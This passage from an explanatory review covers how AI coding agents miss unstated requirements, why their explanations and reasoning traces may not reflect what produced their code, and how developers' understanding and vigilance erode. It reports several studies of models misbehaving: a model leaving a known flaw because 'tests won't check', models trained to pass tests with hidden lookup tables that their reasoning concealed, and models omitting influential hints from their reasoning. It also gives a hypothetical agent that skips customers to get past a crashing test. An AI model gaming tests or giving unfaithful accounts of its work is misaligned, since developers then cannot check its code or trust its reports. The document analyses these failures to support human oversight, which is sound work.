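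The rate therefore depends on which requirements the researchers removed. If they had removed only rules like skipping weekends, the rate might have been close to zero. *ICAE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents can ask about missing details, hides the "most unguessable literals", such as intentional typos and obscure constants. This is a reasonable way to test whether an agent asks, but a failure to guess them would reveal nothing about how well the agent reads.

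*Relic* (2026) holds that a benchmark meant to measure whether a system did the task it was given may hide test cases but not requirements. By that standard, a failed hidden test in *DevIntent* is not the model's error. Yao and colleagues use a less strict rule. They count an unstated requirement against the models that skip it, unless most of the models tested do so, in which case they blame the prompt. Under their rule, the prompt would be at fault in most of the 25 *DevIntent* problems where both models always failed, including the unsorted list. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule has a weakness, because models can all skip a requirement that a careful reader would have inferred.

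Haing and colleagues describe their measure as a relative diagnostic and acknowledge that one person's judgement defined the intent behind each problem. According to the main text, the models saw the stated test, but the prompt in the appendix doesn't include it. The original problems may also have been in the models' training data, which would make the missing requirements easier to guess and the rate too low.

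The rate could be lower in ordinary work, because an agent can find some requirements elsewhere in the project, or higher, because real software has more unwritten rules than a short exercise. So neither 54.5% nor 63.5% is an estimate of how often an assistant will misunderstand a developer. The study is better evidence of how much a short prompt can leave out while the code still passes its test. A more capable model would guess more of the conventional requirements, but it could not work out that `'1234'` should become `'4321'`.

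### When the prompt did state the requirement

Models also fail to do what a prompt plainly asks. Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Intent†Coding*, built a benchmark from four simple kinds of constraint: the type of number to return, the kind of collection, its length, and the range of its values. DeepSeek-Coder, a small open model, met every constraint in 93% of problems with two constraints, but in only 23% of problems with four. If the model were equally likely to meet each constraint, regardless of the others, it would have met all four in about 86% of problems, so the constraints seem to interfere with each other.

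In one example, the prompt is to check whether a number can be written as the sum of exactly four positive even numbers. DeepSeek-Coder's code correctly rejects odd totals but searches all positive numbers instead of only even ones. It returns `True` for 6, because 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6, although the prompt lists 6 as an example that should return `False`.

The researchers looked at the scores the model gave possible next tokens when it chose the start of the search. With the request hidden, `1` scored 0.419 and `2` scored 0.242. With the request visible, the scores were 0.407 and 0.359. The request raised the score of the correct token, `2`, but `1` still scored higher.

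Their method amplifies the request's effect on the scores. At each token, it computes the scores with and without the request, then adds a multiple of the difference to the scores computed with the request. At full strength, the score for `2` rises to 0.359 + 0.117 = 0.476 and the score for `1` falls to 0.407 − 0.012 = 0.395, so the model picks `2`. The method combines six strengths from zero to full. On the problems with four constraints, it raised DeepSeek-Coder's accuracy from 23% to 39%, and that of Qwen2.5-Coder, another open model, from 46% to 65%.

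These models are old and mostly small, and current ones would meet such constraints much more easily. But models still miss stated requirements in larger tasks. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed, the most common complaint was that the agent had violated an explicit constraint, which occurred in 38% of episodes. Yao and colleagues found that 34.4% of 4,487 benchmark solutions by recent models passed the official tests but violated a requirement of the task. The rate ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on another benchmark. The audits in *SWE-Proof* found a rate of roughly 30% on SWE-bench Verified with a different model, so such figures probably depend a good deal on how the auditors decide what a task requires.

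Amplifying the request would not have sorted the list of unique elements, because the request didn't mention sorting.

### Who can check an unstated requirement

Anybody who has the prompt can check a stated requirement. A review by a colleague or a second model, or a test based on the prompt's example, could reveal that the code gives the wrong answer for 6. The requirement that the payroll function skip public holidays isn't in the prompt, so the developer has to check it herself, since she either knows the rule or knows to look it up.

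She also has to think of it at the right moment, and the code does little to remind her. Kasibatla and colleagues point out that people find it easier to recognise a consideration than to recall it unprompted, which is one argument for assistants that ask questions before writing code. One participant said they would have missed at least five of their own decisions without such questions.

Without such a prompt, the payroll developer could list the firm's non-working days before reading the function, then look for each of them in the code. For the reversed dates, she would first have to decide what the function should return.

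## Why the reasons behind generated code are hard to obtain

A developer asks a coding agent for a nightly job that sends each customer's invoice through an online invoicing service. The agent returns this function:

```python
def send_invoices(customers):
    for customer in customers:
        if customer.region == "CH":
            continue
        for attempt in range(5):
            if post_invoice(customer):
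                break
```

The code tries to send an invoice to every customer except those in region CH, which is Switzerland, and gives up on an invoice after four retries. The developer's prompt mentioned neither retries nor Switzerland.

Either detail could be a mistake, a copied habit or a deliberate choice. The invoicing service may block anybody who sends a sixth request, which would make four retries a sensible limit. The agent may have copied the number from another file in the project, where it suits a different service. Or the invoicing service's documentation may ask for five retries, and the code wrongly counts the first attempt as one of them. The code may skip Swiss customers because a separate system bills them, because an old script left them out during a migration that ended last year, or because Swiss invoices caused a crash in a test and skipping them made it go away.

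The developer needs to know whether a separate system invoices Swiss customers. If one does and she deletes the skip, they will receive two invoices. If none does and she keeps it, they will receive no invoice, and the error may go unnoticed because customers seldom complain about a missing bill.

The obvious thing to do is ask the agent. A short argument suggests that its answer won't settle the matter:

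1. To tell a mistake from a deliberate choice, a developer often needs the rationale, the reason for writing the code one way and not another.
2. The code doesn't contain the rationale.
3. A developer can usually ask a human partner, who has to answer for the reply.
4. An assistant's reply is further generated text, which may not report what produced the code.

The conclusion is largely right, but all four premises need some qualification.

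### When a developer needs the reason

Some code is right or wrong whatever the reason behind it. If the company has to invoice every customer and no other system does it, the job is faulty even if the agent deliberately skipped customers in Switzerland. The same goes for the payroll developer's choice between `<` and `<=`. On this view, correctness depends only on the specification.

Checking code against a specification works when the specification covers the point and the developer knows what it requires. But few specifications state how often a program should retry a request, and she may not know that there is a rule about Switzerland. Knowing the reason for the code can help her decide where to look. If the reason given is that a separate system bills Swiss customers, she can check it with one message to the finance department. Without that explanation, she could spend a morning working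 out why the code contains a `continue`.

Knowing the reason also helps her decide what else to inspect. If the agent copied the skip from an old script, it may have copied other outdated rules too. If it skipped Switzerland to avoid a crash, it may have avoided other crashes in the same way.

Murphy et al. (2026), in *Abductive Vibe Coding*, propose treating an agent's rationale as a set of claims to check. In one of their examples, the agent claims that a program's explanations are never speculative or accusatory. This splits into a claim that a certain list contains every phrase the program can print, which a tool can verify from the source code, and a claim that no phrase on the list is speculative or accusatory, which the user can judge by reading it. Neither check depends on why the agent wrote the program that way, so a rationale can be useful even if it isn't a true account of those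 reasons, as long as somebody can check its claims.

### What the code leaves out

*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) is the classic argument that programs don't contain the reasons behind them. Naur held that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers build up, and that code and documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. People who have a theory in this sense can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

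According to Naur, programmers who have the theory of a program can explain how each part relates to the world outside the program, explain why each part is what it is, and see how best to fit in a change. The program's documents can't do these things for them. For the invoice job, that would mean knowing who bills Swiss customers, why the code stops after four retries, and what to alter if the company opened an office in Austria. Programmers can cite design rules to support their choices, but Naur thought that deciding whether a rule applies could not be reduced to further rules.

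His main example is a compiler that one group had written and a second group wanted to extend to a slightly larger language. The second group received the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from the first group. Even so, several of its major proposals ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and added patches that would have ruined the compiler's structure. The first group spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without such advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it ineffective.

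The second group had the relevant information on paper but failed to see where it applied, which fits Naur's view that the hard part is recognising what an existing design can already do. The example doesn't support his broader claim that nobody could rebuild a program's theory from its documentation alone. The reason for a single choice is often easy to write down. A comment such as "the service blocks callers after five requests a minute" would explain the four retries to anyone who reads it.

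Some recent work argues that programmers should write down much more of a program's theory. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) claims the opposite of Naur's view. It argues that because coding agents retain nothing between sessions, the theory has to be stored outside them, mainly in the code. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) also holds that good prose can convey a program's theory. It notes that if Naur were right, a model could never learn the theory, and only the programmer could hold it.

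Written explanations of code help most when the writer knew the reasons for it. If the agent writes a comment along with the code, the developer has to check the comment too. The code may not show whether the agent understood the request. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) points out that generated code can be fluent even when it implements a misunderstanding.

Naur described old programs as dead once the teams that had their theory broke up, even if the programs still ran. Code that a developer accepts without understanding starts out in much the same condition, because there may never have been anyone who could explain it.

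### Asking a human partner

*What is it like to program with artificial intelligence?* (Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) compares AI assistance with other ways of getting code. When programmers copy code from the web, they can often see its source and other people's comments on it. Generated code usually comes without a source, so a developer can't easily tell whether the model produced something new or repeated code from its training data. If a developer had found code that retries four times in a forum post about an old invoicing service, the post would have given her a good clue to the reason for the retries.

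Sarkar and colleagues considered the comparison with pair programming "relatively superficial", partly because an assistant doesn't require anybody to justify decisions aloud. Ma and colleagues describe an older experiment with a computer partner that is consistent with this view. Productivity and code quality were similar to those of human pairs, and the computer partner passed on knowledge, but it failed at logical explanation and discussion.

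In *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots*, Welter, Schneider and colleagues (2025) measured how often programmers tried to fill gaps in their knowledge while working with another programmer or with Copilot. Nineteen students had 45 minutes to add features to a small password manager. Twelve worked in pairs, and the other seven worked alone with Copilot while thinking aloud. The researchers divided the recordings into episodes, each starting when somebody asked for knowledge or offered it.

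Human pairs averaged 35.0 episodes per session, and Copilot users averaged 18.0. Some episodes ended in understanding and others in trust, meaning that the programmer accepted a contribution without fully understanding it. The study's example of trust is "If Copilot says so, it'll be right." The share of episodes that ended in trust was more than twice as high with Copilot as in human pairs. Since Copilot users had about half as many episodes, they probably took something on trust about as many times per session as the pairs did, or slightly more. They had far fewer of the other exchanges, including quick questions that a partner could answer at once.

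Human conversation also had a drawback, since about one in eight episodes in the pairs ended because the partners got sidetracked. This almost never happened with Copilot. Participants also learned from Copilot's suggestions without asking a question. Most of them didn't know the database library and forgot to save their changes with a commit statement, but after Copilot suggested the statement in one function, they realised that they needed it in others.

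We can't infer much about current assistants from the difference in quick questions, because this version of Copilot only made suggestions and participants couldn't easily ask it questions. Developers can now ask an assistant a question as easily as they can ask a colleague, and will often get a longer answer. Welter and colleagues didn't test whether the answers from people or Copilot were true.

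People's answers about their own reasons can be false. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but they explained their choices by describing qualities of the stockings. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have had any effect.

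A programmer who types `<` out of habit may invent a reason in the same way when a colleague asks about it. But programmers are aware of many of their reasons for code, unlike the influence of a stocking's position. If a colleague skipped Switzerland because finance told him to, he had an explicit reason when he wrote the line, and he may still have the email. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report causes correctly when the causes were noticeable and plausible.

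A colleague is also accountable for his answer. If he is wrong, he may have to fix the job, and people will be less likely to believe him next time. This makes him less likely to bluff and more likely to say "I don't remember" or look it up. Nobody can hold an assistant accountable in this way, and if its explanation is false, the developer still has to deal with the missing invoices.

### Asking the assistant

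When the developer asks why the code skips Switzerland, the model generates its reply token by token, the same way it generated the code. It doesn't look up what led it to output `"CH"`, because no record of that exists in a form it could quote.

The reply could still draw on the real cause. If the old script is still in the conversation, the model may mention it. The model also processes the earlier code again as it answers, and its intermediate computations may carry some information about what made that line likely. But the reply may not use this information. Programmers have written a lot about why software retries requests, so a model can produce a sensible paragraph about balancing reliability against server load whether or not that tradeoff affected the code.

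The developer can roughly gauge how much the reply depends on what happened in the session by pasting the function into a new chat, without the rest of the conversation, and asking why it retries four times. If she gets the same explanation, it could have come from reading the code alone. It may still be true, but she learns no more from it about the code's origin than she would from a knowledgeable programmer who hadn't seen the session. It may also make her more confident without improving her judgment, as incomplete comments did in the assertion experiment.

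There may be no intention behind the code for the model to report. A colleague who chooses four retries is usually trying to achieve something, but whether a language model tries to achieve anything is disputed. The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to discuss such cases without settling the dispute. Taking the "intentional stance" means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. A chess player who thinks "the computer wants to protect its queen" may predict its moves very well without knowing anything about its circuits.

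In Dennett's sense of intention, the agent skipped Switzerland "to make the test pass" if that description predicts what it does in other situations. The developer could fix the crash, rerun the original request several times, and see whether the skip disappears. This kind of intention shows up in a pattern of behaviour, and the agent's explanation is just one more behaviour to fit into that pattern.

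If the model has no intentions in any sense, the question of whether a line of code was a mistake or a deliberate choice has no answer. The developer can still ask what caused the line and whether it does what she needs. For example, the model may have copied the line from an old script without deciding to.

### Wrong explanations and unfaithful ones

An explanation can fail in two ways. It is wrong if what it claims about the program or the world is false. It is unfaithful if it doesn't report what in fact led the model to its output. Suppose the agent replies, "I skip Swiss customers because a separate system bills them." There are four possibilities:

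| What led the model to skip them | A separate system does bill them | No separate system bills them |
|---|---|---|
| The belief, true or false, that a separate system bills them | Right and faithful | Wrong but faithful |
| A test that crashed on Swiss invoices | Right but unfaithful | Wrong and unfaithful |

("Belief" here can mean no more than a statement in the text the model was working from.)

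The developer can find out which column she is in by asking the finance department, and that is all she needs to decide whether to keep the skip. Finding out which row she is in is much harder, and it matters mainly for the rest of the agent's work. An agent that left out customers to get past a crash may have done the same elsewhere, even if it happened to be right about Switzerland.

Studies of model explanations often measure only one of these failures, and a high rate of one doesn't imply a high rate of the other.

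### Plans written before the code

Many current models generate a reasoning trace before they answer. For a coding agent, the trace may be several paragraphs about what the task requires, how the existing code works and what to change. The trace is in context when the model writes the code, so it can shape the result, unlike an explanation written afterwards. A plan in the trace is therefore better evidence of why the code looks as it does, provided that the model followed it.

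The code a model writes doesn't always match its reasoning. *Are They All Good?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,023 pieces of code, and the reasoning behind them, from three models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1. It reports that 18.5% of correct reasoning traces led to wrong code, though the counts in its results table give 56 out of 241, or about 23%. Of the programs that passed their tests, 11.9% came with faulty reasoning.

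The rate differs greatly between tasks. In the same table, wrong code followed 12 of 182 correct traces (7%) when the model had to write a single function, and 44 of 59 (75%) when it had to add a feature to a large project. Correct reasoning therefore seems to predict correct code much better for small functions than for large changes. However, the reviewers who judged the reasoning could see whether the code had failed, which may have influenced them. For DeepSeek-R1's single functions, they rated the reasoning correct in all 70 cases where the code passed and incorrect in all 160 where it failed, and such perfect agreement is suspicious. The three models are also nearly two years old.

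An example from Zhang and colleagues shows how a plan can be sound and still omit the reason a developer wants. The task was to remove "the trailing" separator from file paths, such as the slash at the end of `photos/`. It was unclear whether to remove one slash or both when a path ended in two. The model's plan was to remove the trailing separator, and its code used Python's `rstrip` method, which removes all of them. A developer couldn't tell from the plan whether that was deliberate. The plan for the invoice job might likewise include "retry on failure" without mentioning the number four.

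More recent evidence suggests that traces can at least help explain mistakes. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran four open-weight models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A language model extracted every checkable claim about the task from the traces, an average of 191 per attempt, and an agent compared each claim with the original code and documentation. The researchers estimate that at least 9.6% of the claims were false. The agent rejected 5.5% of the claims about what the task required, but 13.5% of those about how the existing code worked and 14.7% of those about what a proposed fix would achieve.

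In one case, a model added a method to validate the settings for Redis, a data store, and wrote in its reasoning that the program would call this method when it loaded its configuration. The program validated only the top-level sections of the configuration and never called the method, so invalid settings got through. The claim was wrong, but it looks like a faithful account of why the model wrote the method, since the code makes sense if the claim is true. A developer who read the claim could have checked it, and might have found the fault sooner than by reading the method, which was correct.

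The researchers traced 127 of the 188 failed patches to false claims in the reasoning. They then replayed each attempt to just before the agent submitted its patch, told the agent that a particular claim was false, and let it revise its work. The agent fixed the related defect in 89.0% of cases, but only 11.5% of these corrections were enough to complete the task. This is indirect evidence that the false claims caused the defects, because the correction came after the code was finished and told the agent roughly what was wrong. An ordinary bug report might have had the same effect.

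False claims are also too common to be a useful warning sign on their own. They appeared in 96.7% of the successful attempts, which often succeeded anyway because the agent later corrected itself or the patch didn't depend on the claim. In failed attempts, only about one in 26 false claims led to a defect.

A trace sometimes shows whether a flaw was a mistake or a choice. In the study by Wang and colleagues, one model wrote code that made a new method wrongly appear in loops over a list's contents. The patch passed its tests, and someone reading only the code might have taken the flaw for an oversight. The trace shows that the model had considered the flaw and left it in because "tests won't check".

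### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

A trace can also omit what influenced the model's answer. Researchers usually test for this by planting an influence, so that they know the real one. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. If the hint changed a model's answer, a faithful trace should include it. The hint appeared in 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces in such cases, and in 39% of DeepSeek-R1's. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length and apparent care are no sign that a trace is complete.

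Those figures don't hold for all models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. How a model was trained predicted its rate better than its size did. The overall rate also varied by about 13 percentage points across three methods of measuring the same answers.

Young also cites a result from logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This result may be closer to everyday programming, because most of what an agent reads in a project is there to help it. If the same pattern held for code, the agent might not mention the old script that led it to skip Switzerland, because the script looked like useful guidance.

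*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) defines a faithful trace by three conditions. P is the prompt, C is the reasoning and A is the answer.

- The reasoning is *sufficient* if it leaves little doubt about the answer, or H(A | C) is low. H measures uncertainty.
- It is *complete* if the prompt adds almost nothing once the reasoning is known, or I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. I measures how much P reveals about A beyond what C already does.
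- It is *necessary* if changing the reasoning would change the answer.

Reasoning is especially hard to make complete for code, because a paragraph of it can't determine every name, number and boundary case in 300 lines. The model has to take many of these from the prompt or from its training, and the number four may well be one of them.

The researchers also trained small Gemma models to repair faulty programs and rewarded them for passing tests the models could see. The models learned to cheat by writing a lookup table, a list that pairs each test's input with its expected output. They soon passed nearly all the visible tests, but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the models' reasoning almost never mentioned the lookup tables and instead described analysing the bug.

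Jia and colleagues then changed the training so that models would rely more on their reasoning and less on shortcuts from the prompt to the answer. One method let only the reasoning part of each response directly affect what the model learned. With three of the four methods they tried, the models still cheated but mentioned the lookup tables far more often in their reasoning. This suggests that unfaithful reasoning comes partly from training, and that developers could reduce it.

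The experiment is weak evidence about commercial assistants, because the researchers designed the training to reward cheating. They also counted a trace as mentioning the table only if it contained lookup code, so their main measure would have missed a plan described in words. A developer who read the program would have seen the table at once, so the code was a better guide than the reasoning to what the model had done. In the invoice job, by contrast, the code doesn't show where the number four came from.

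### What the developer gets to see

Developers often can't read the model's reasoning trace. Wang and colleagues studied only open-weight models because companies typically don't expose the full reasoning of their commercial models, and *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) notes that the reasoning of OpenAI's models is not public. In these cases, developers see only the answer, perhaps with a summary of the reasoning.

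The answer can leave out influences that the trace mentions. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) looked at 10,506 cases in which the same 12 models had given the wrong answer that a hint suggested. The researcher searched both texts for words related to the hint:

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
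| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Reading only the answers would have revealed the hint in about a third of cases, and reading the reasoning too would have raised that to 88%. The gap was especially large for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the highest rate of acknowledging hints in *Lie to Me* but mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 92.5% of the cases here. Word searches are a crude method, since a model can use a word like "pattern" or "source" without referring to a hint. Some of the wrong answers might also have occurred without the hint. The questions were multiple-choice, so the percentages don't carry over to code.

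If the developer can read the trace for the invoice job, she may find a remark that Swiss invoices kept crashing. That would be strong evidence of a shortcut, because a model would have little reason to write it otherwise. If the trace never mentions Switzerland, the explanation could still be the old script, the crash or the separate billing system, and she still has to ask the finance department.

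## Whether the developer is still able to check

The finance department can tell the developer whether the invoice job should skip Swiss customers, but she will ask only if she notices that the job skips them. To notice, she has to understand what the `continue` does, pay attention as she reads the code, and be willing to suspect that the agent got it wrong.

*Understanding* means knowing what code does and how it fits into the rest of the program, well enough for the task. *Attention* means concentrating on the parts of the work where a fault could be. *Trust* means being willing to rely on output without confirming it. Trust is well calibrated if it matches the tool's reliability, and *overreliance* means accepting output more often than that reliability justifies.

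Working with an assistant can weaken each of these. Developers build much of their understanding by writing code, which the assistant now does for them. It is hard to stay attentive when someone else is doing the work, and developers tend to trust a tool that is nearly always right too much when it is wrong.

### Finding faults in one's own code

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured how well programmers understand code they have just produced with a model. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each received three small Java tasks: removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. They solved one task by hand and one with a chat assistant, and for the third they only read the description. The researchers varied which task was done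 in which way.

Each solution had to pass the researchers' tests. The researchers then planted faults in the code, such as a reversed condition or a number that was off by one, and asked participants to find them without running anything. Each participant searched their own two solutions and a ready-made solution to the third task. The researchers had kept this part secret so that nobody would study the code more closely than usual.

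| | Written by hand | Written with the assistant | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average length of the search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Modelled time per fault | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Found faults that participants put down to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

The modelled times come from a statistical analysis that adjusts for the task, its order and the participant's experience. Participants needed about 22% less time per fault in handwritten code than in code made with the assistant, but the confidence interval runs from about 1% to 38%, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The difference between code made with the assistant and unseen code is much larger and more certain. Participants evidently learned a good deal about the code they made with the assistant by writing prompts, judging the answers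 and fitting them together.

The assistant also saved participants far more time than they lost. Programming took an average of 14 minutes and 31 seconds with it and 24 minutes and 41 seconds without it, while the later search for faults took only half a minute longer. The more serious problem was that the share of faults they missed rose from 11.5% to 20%.

The screen recordings show little sign that participants spent any of the ten minutes they saved on extra checking. While solving the tasks, 26 participants ran the program when working by hand and 25 when working with the assistant. Twenty-five ran the tests without the assistant and 27 with it. Ten participants said afterwards that they had checked the generated code only superficially. "Tests pass, zap, done," one said, and called it a problem for their future self.

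Before the search, participants rated how well they understood each of their solutions. Of the 33 whose ratings the researchers could use, 18 rated both solutions the same, 12 rated the handwritten one higher, and 3 rated the generated one higher. The ratings were informative, since each extra point on the five-point scale went with about 20% less time per fault. But a developer who feels she understands the generated code as well as her own has no cue to reread it, and more than half of these participants felt that way.

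The 80% figure probably overstates how many of an assistant's own faults a developer would catch. Participants had already seen a working version of the code, so they could sometimes spot a planted fault because a line had changed. In the payroll function, the faulty comparison operator was there from the start, so remembering the code would not help the developer find it. Participants also knew that there were faults to find.

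The tasks were small, each requiring participants to write one method. The model, Qwen3-32B, was also modest, and the researchers ran it on their own computers in compressed form with its reasoning switched off. In ten trial runs, it never solved the grades task on the first attempt from the description alone. Current models would solve all three tasks immediately, leaving participants less to do and less to learn from. The researchers point out that a stronger model might also write code closer to what developers expect, which would make it easier to understand. In an exploratory analysis, participants who used more of the generated code and copied more of the task description into their prompts took longer to find each fault.

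### When an agent does the editing

An agent leaves the developer with less to do than a chatbot does. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web version of a tic-tac-toe variant. Some worked with an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of five lines or fewer, so they had to write or adapt nearly everything themselves. All of the students then answered 12 questions about their own code.

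Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, a large difference. They could review every edit as a diff and read the agent's summaries, but this did not make up for not writing the code.

The questions tested whether students could recognise elements of their code, pick out the version of a snippet they had used, explain what a snippet was for, and predict what would happen if it changed. Agent users did worse on all of these except predicting the effect of a change, which is arguably closest to what a developer does when checking code. They may therefore have lost more of their knowledge of what was in the program than of their ability to reason about a snippet in front of them.

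Students who let the editor accept the agent's changes automatically, or who pasted the task into the prompt, tended to understand less. Working this way may have reduced their understanding, or less motivated students may have chosen to work this way. Prior knowledge helped students in both groups answer the comprehension questions. But among students who used the agent, it made no difference to how well the first version of the website worked, so a working website was no longer evidence that the student knew web programming.

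### Learning while working with an assistant

Developers also need general knowledge to check code, such as how a library behaves when something fails. They often pick this up on the job. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers, most with at least four years' experience, to do two short tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used it before. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions, and everyone could search the web. All 52 then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

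The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The paper gives the difference as 17%, and a summary by Anthropic, where the research took place, gives averages of 50% and 67%. The group with the assistant was not significantly faster, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

The groups differed most on debugging questions and least on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin suggest this is because participants without the assistant ran into more errors, a median of three against one, and had to work out the causes. Some of those errors came from misusing Trio, so people had to learn how it works. If the explanation is right, an assistant that prevents mistakes also removes some of the practice developers need to recognise them. However, the comparison between kinds of question was exploratory,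 and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure how much either group would remember a month later.

Participants' scores seem to have depended heavily on how they used the assistant. The four who simply had it write the code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39%. The seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and averaged 65%. The two who had it generate code and then asked about the code until they understood it averaged 86%. The four who repeatedly asked it to fix or verify their code had the lowest average, 24%. These groups are tiny and participants chose their own approach, so the scores may partly reflect differences between the participants themselves. Retyping the generated code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference.

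### Studies that found no loss

Other experiments found no clear loss of understanding. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added features to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines, first without Copilot and then with it. With Copilot they worked faster and passed more tests, and their scores on questions about the application did not change significantly. But by the time they used Copilot, they had already spent half an hour in the same code, and that familiarity may have hidden a loss of understanding. With only 15 participants, the study could also easily have missed one.

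Oertel and colleagues cite a 21-participant experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues that found no major difference in comprehension between working with and without AI. But participants who let the AI direct their work did well only while they had it, and struggled with the comprehension questions.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which reviews trials in several fields, describes one with the opposite result. In that trial, by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised the unaided test scores of 211 participants by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of that gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they had to work without it.

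Across these studies, people who asked for explanations or kept returning to the code understood more than people who delegated. In the experiment by Qiao and colleagues, participants with high comprehension scores went from writing code to viewing it 4.7 times as often as those with low scores. None of the studies assigned people to one style or the other, so they don't establish that a developer who delegates would understand more if she changed her habits, though this is plausible. There is fairly strong evidence that an assistant can reduce understanding, at least for people who hand over most of the work, but only weak evidence that this is unavoidable.

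### Cognitive debt

In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared releasing immature code to borrowing money, because it speeds a team up at first and slows it down later. *Cognitive debt* extends the comparison to the gap between how well developers understand their software and how well their work requires them to. Oertel and colleagues use a similar definition, taken from Tavantzis and colleagues' review of practitioners' writing. Other researchers use the term for a team's loss of shared understanding, or for the mental disengagement of people who write essays with ChatGPT.

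The definition doesn't require anyone to understand everything. As long as the payroll function works and nobody has to change it or vouch for it, the developer can forget how it counts days without going into debt. If the firm opens an office in a country where the weekend falls on Friday and Saturday, she needs to know where the function defines the weekend, so her debt grows even though she understands the function as well as she did before.

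Cognitive debt differs from verification debt, the checks that developers have skipped. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, every solution had passed its tests before the search for faults began, yet participants understood some better than others. A developer can test code thoroughly and still be unable to explain it. The extreme case is Naur's dead programs, which still run although nobody is left who knows why they work as they do.

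There is some evidence that unrestricted use of AI leaves developers less able to maintain software without it. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Sankaranarayanan in which people with unrestricted AI built software as productively as people with more structured assistance. When both groups then had to maintain software without AI, 77% of the unrestricted group failed, compared with 39% of the structured group. Developers at work would rarely have to do maintenance without AI, so these failure rates probably overstate the problem in practice. But a developer who asks an agent to make a change still has to judge the result, which requires some of the same understanding as making the change herself.

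### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers studied people who supervise automatic systems long before coding assistants existed. In the 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating the routine part of a job leaves people to monitor the system and step in when it fails, but takes away the practice that would prepare them to do so.

Later research described two ways supervision goes wrong. *Automation complacency* is a decline in monitoring when a system is usually reliable. After thirty good diffs in a row from an agent, the payroll developer may only glance at the next one and miss the line that leaves out holidays. *Automation bias* is a tendency to defer to a system's output instead of seeking or weighing evidence independently. A developer with this bias might notice that the program counts five working days in Christmas week but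 conclude that the agent must have looked up the rules. Paying closer attention would help with complacency but not with bias, because in that case she has already seen the evidence and dismissed it.

Developers have limited attention, and moving it from a reliable system to something less reliable is often sensible, so neither tendency is simply laziness. But a developer gets little feedback when she has moved too much of it, because a fault she doesn't notice feels the same to her as no fault.

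Burelli and colleagues looked for physical signs of reduced attention in students in Italy and Denmark who programmed with and without AI. With AI, one ratio of brain-wave frequencies was lower during the first task, and participants blinked more during the second. The researchers interpret both as signs of lower mental engagement. But neither sign appeared in both tasks, and heart activity and skin conductance did not differ measurably between the two conditions. Lower engagement could also mean that the task was easier with AI, so these measurements are only weak evidence that people were checking less carefully than they should.

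Calibrated trust would vary with what the code does. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and then watched them program with Google's Gemini. The engineers trusted the assistant about as much with security-critical code as with boilerplate, the standard code that recurs in many projects. None of them included security requirements in their first prompt, even though they knew the risks and some had explained them in the interview minutes earlier. They asked for working code first and left security for the review.

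### Insecure code and misplaced confidence

Much of the concern about overconfidence goes back to an experiment with a model now several generations out of date. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), 47 people, mostly students, attempted five short programming tasks with security pitfalls. All of them could search the web, and 33 could also use an assistant based on OpenAI's original Codex model. The other 14 had no assistant.

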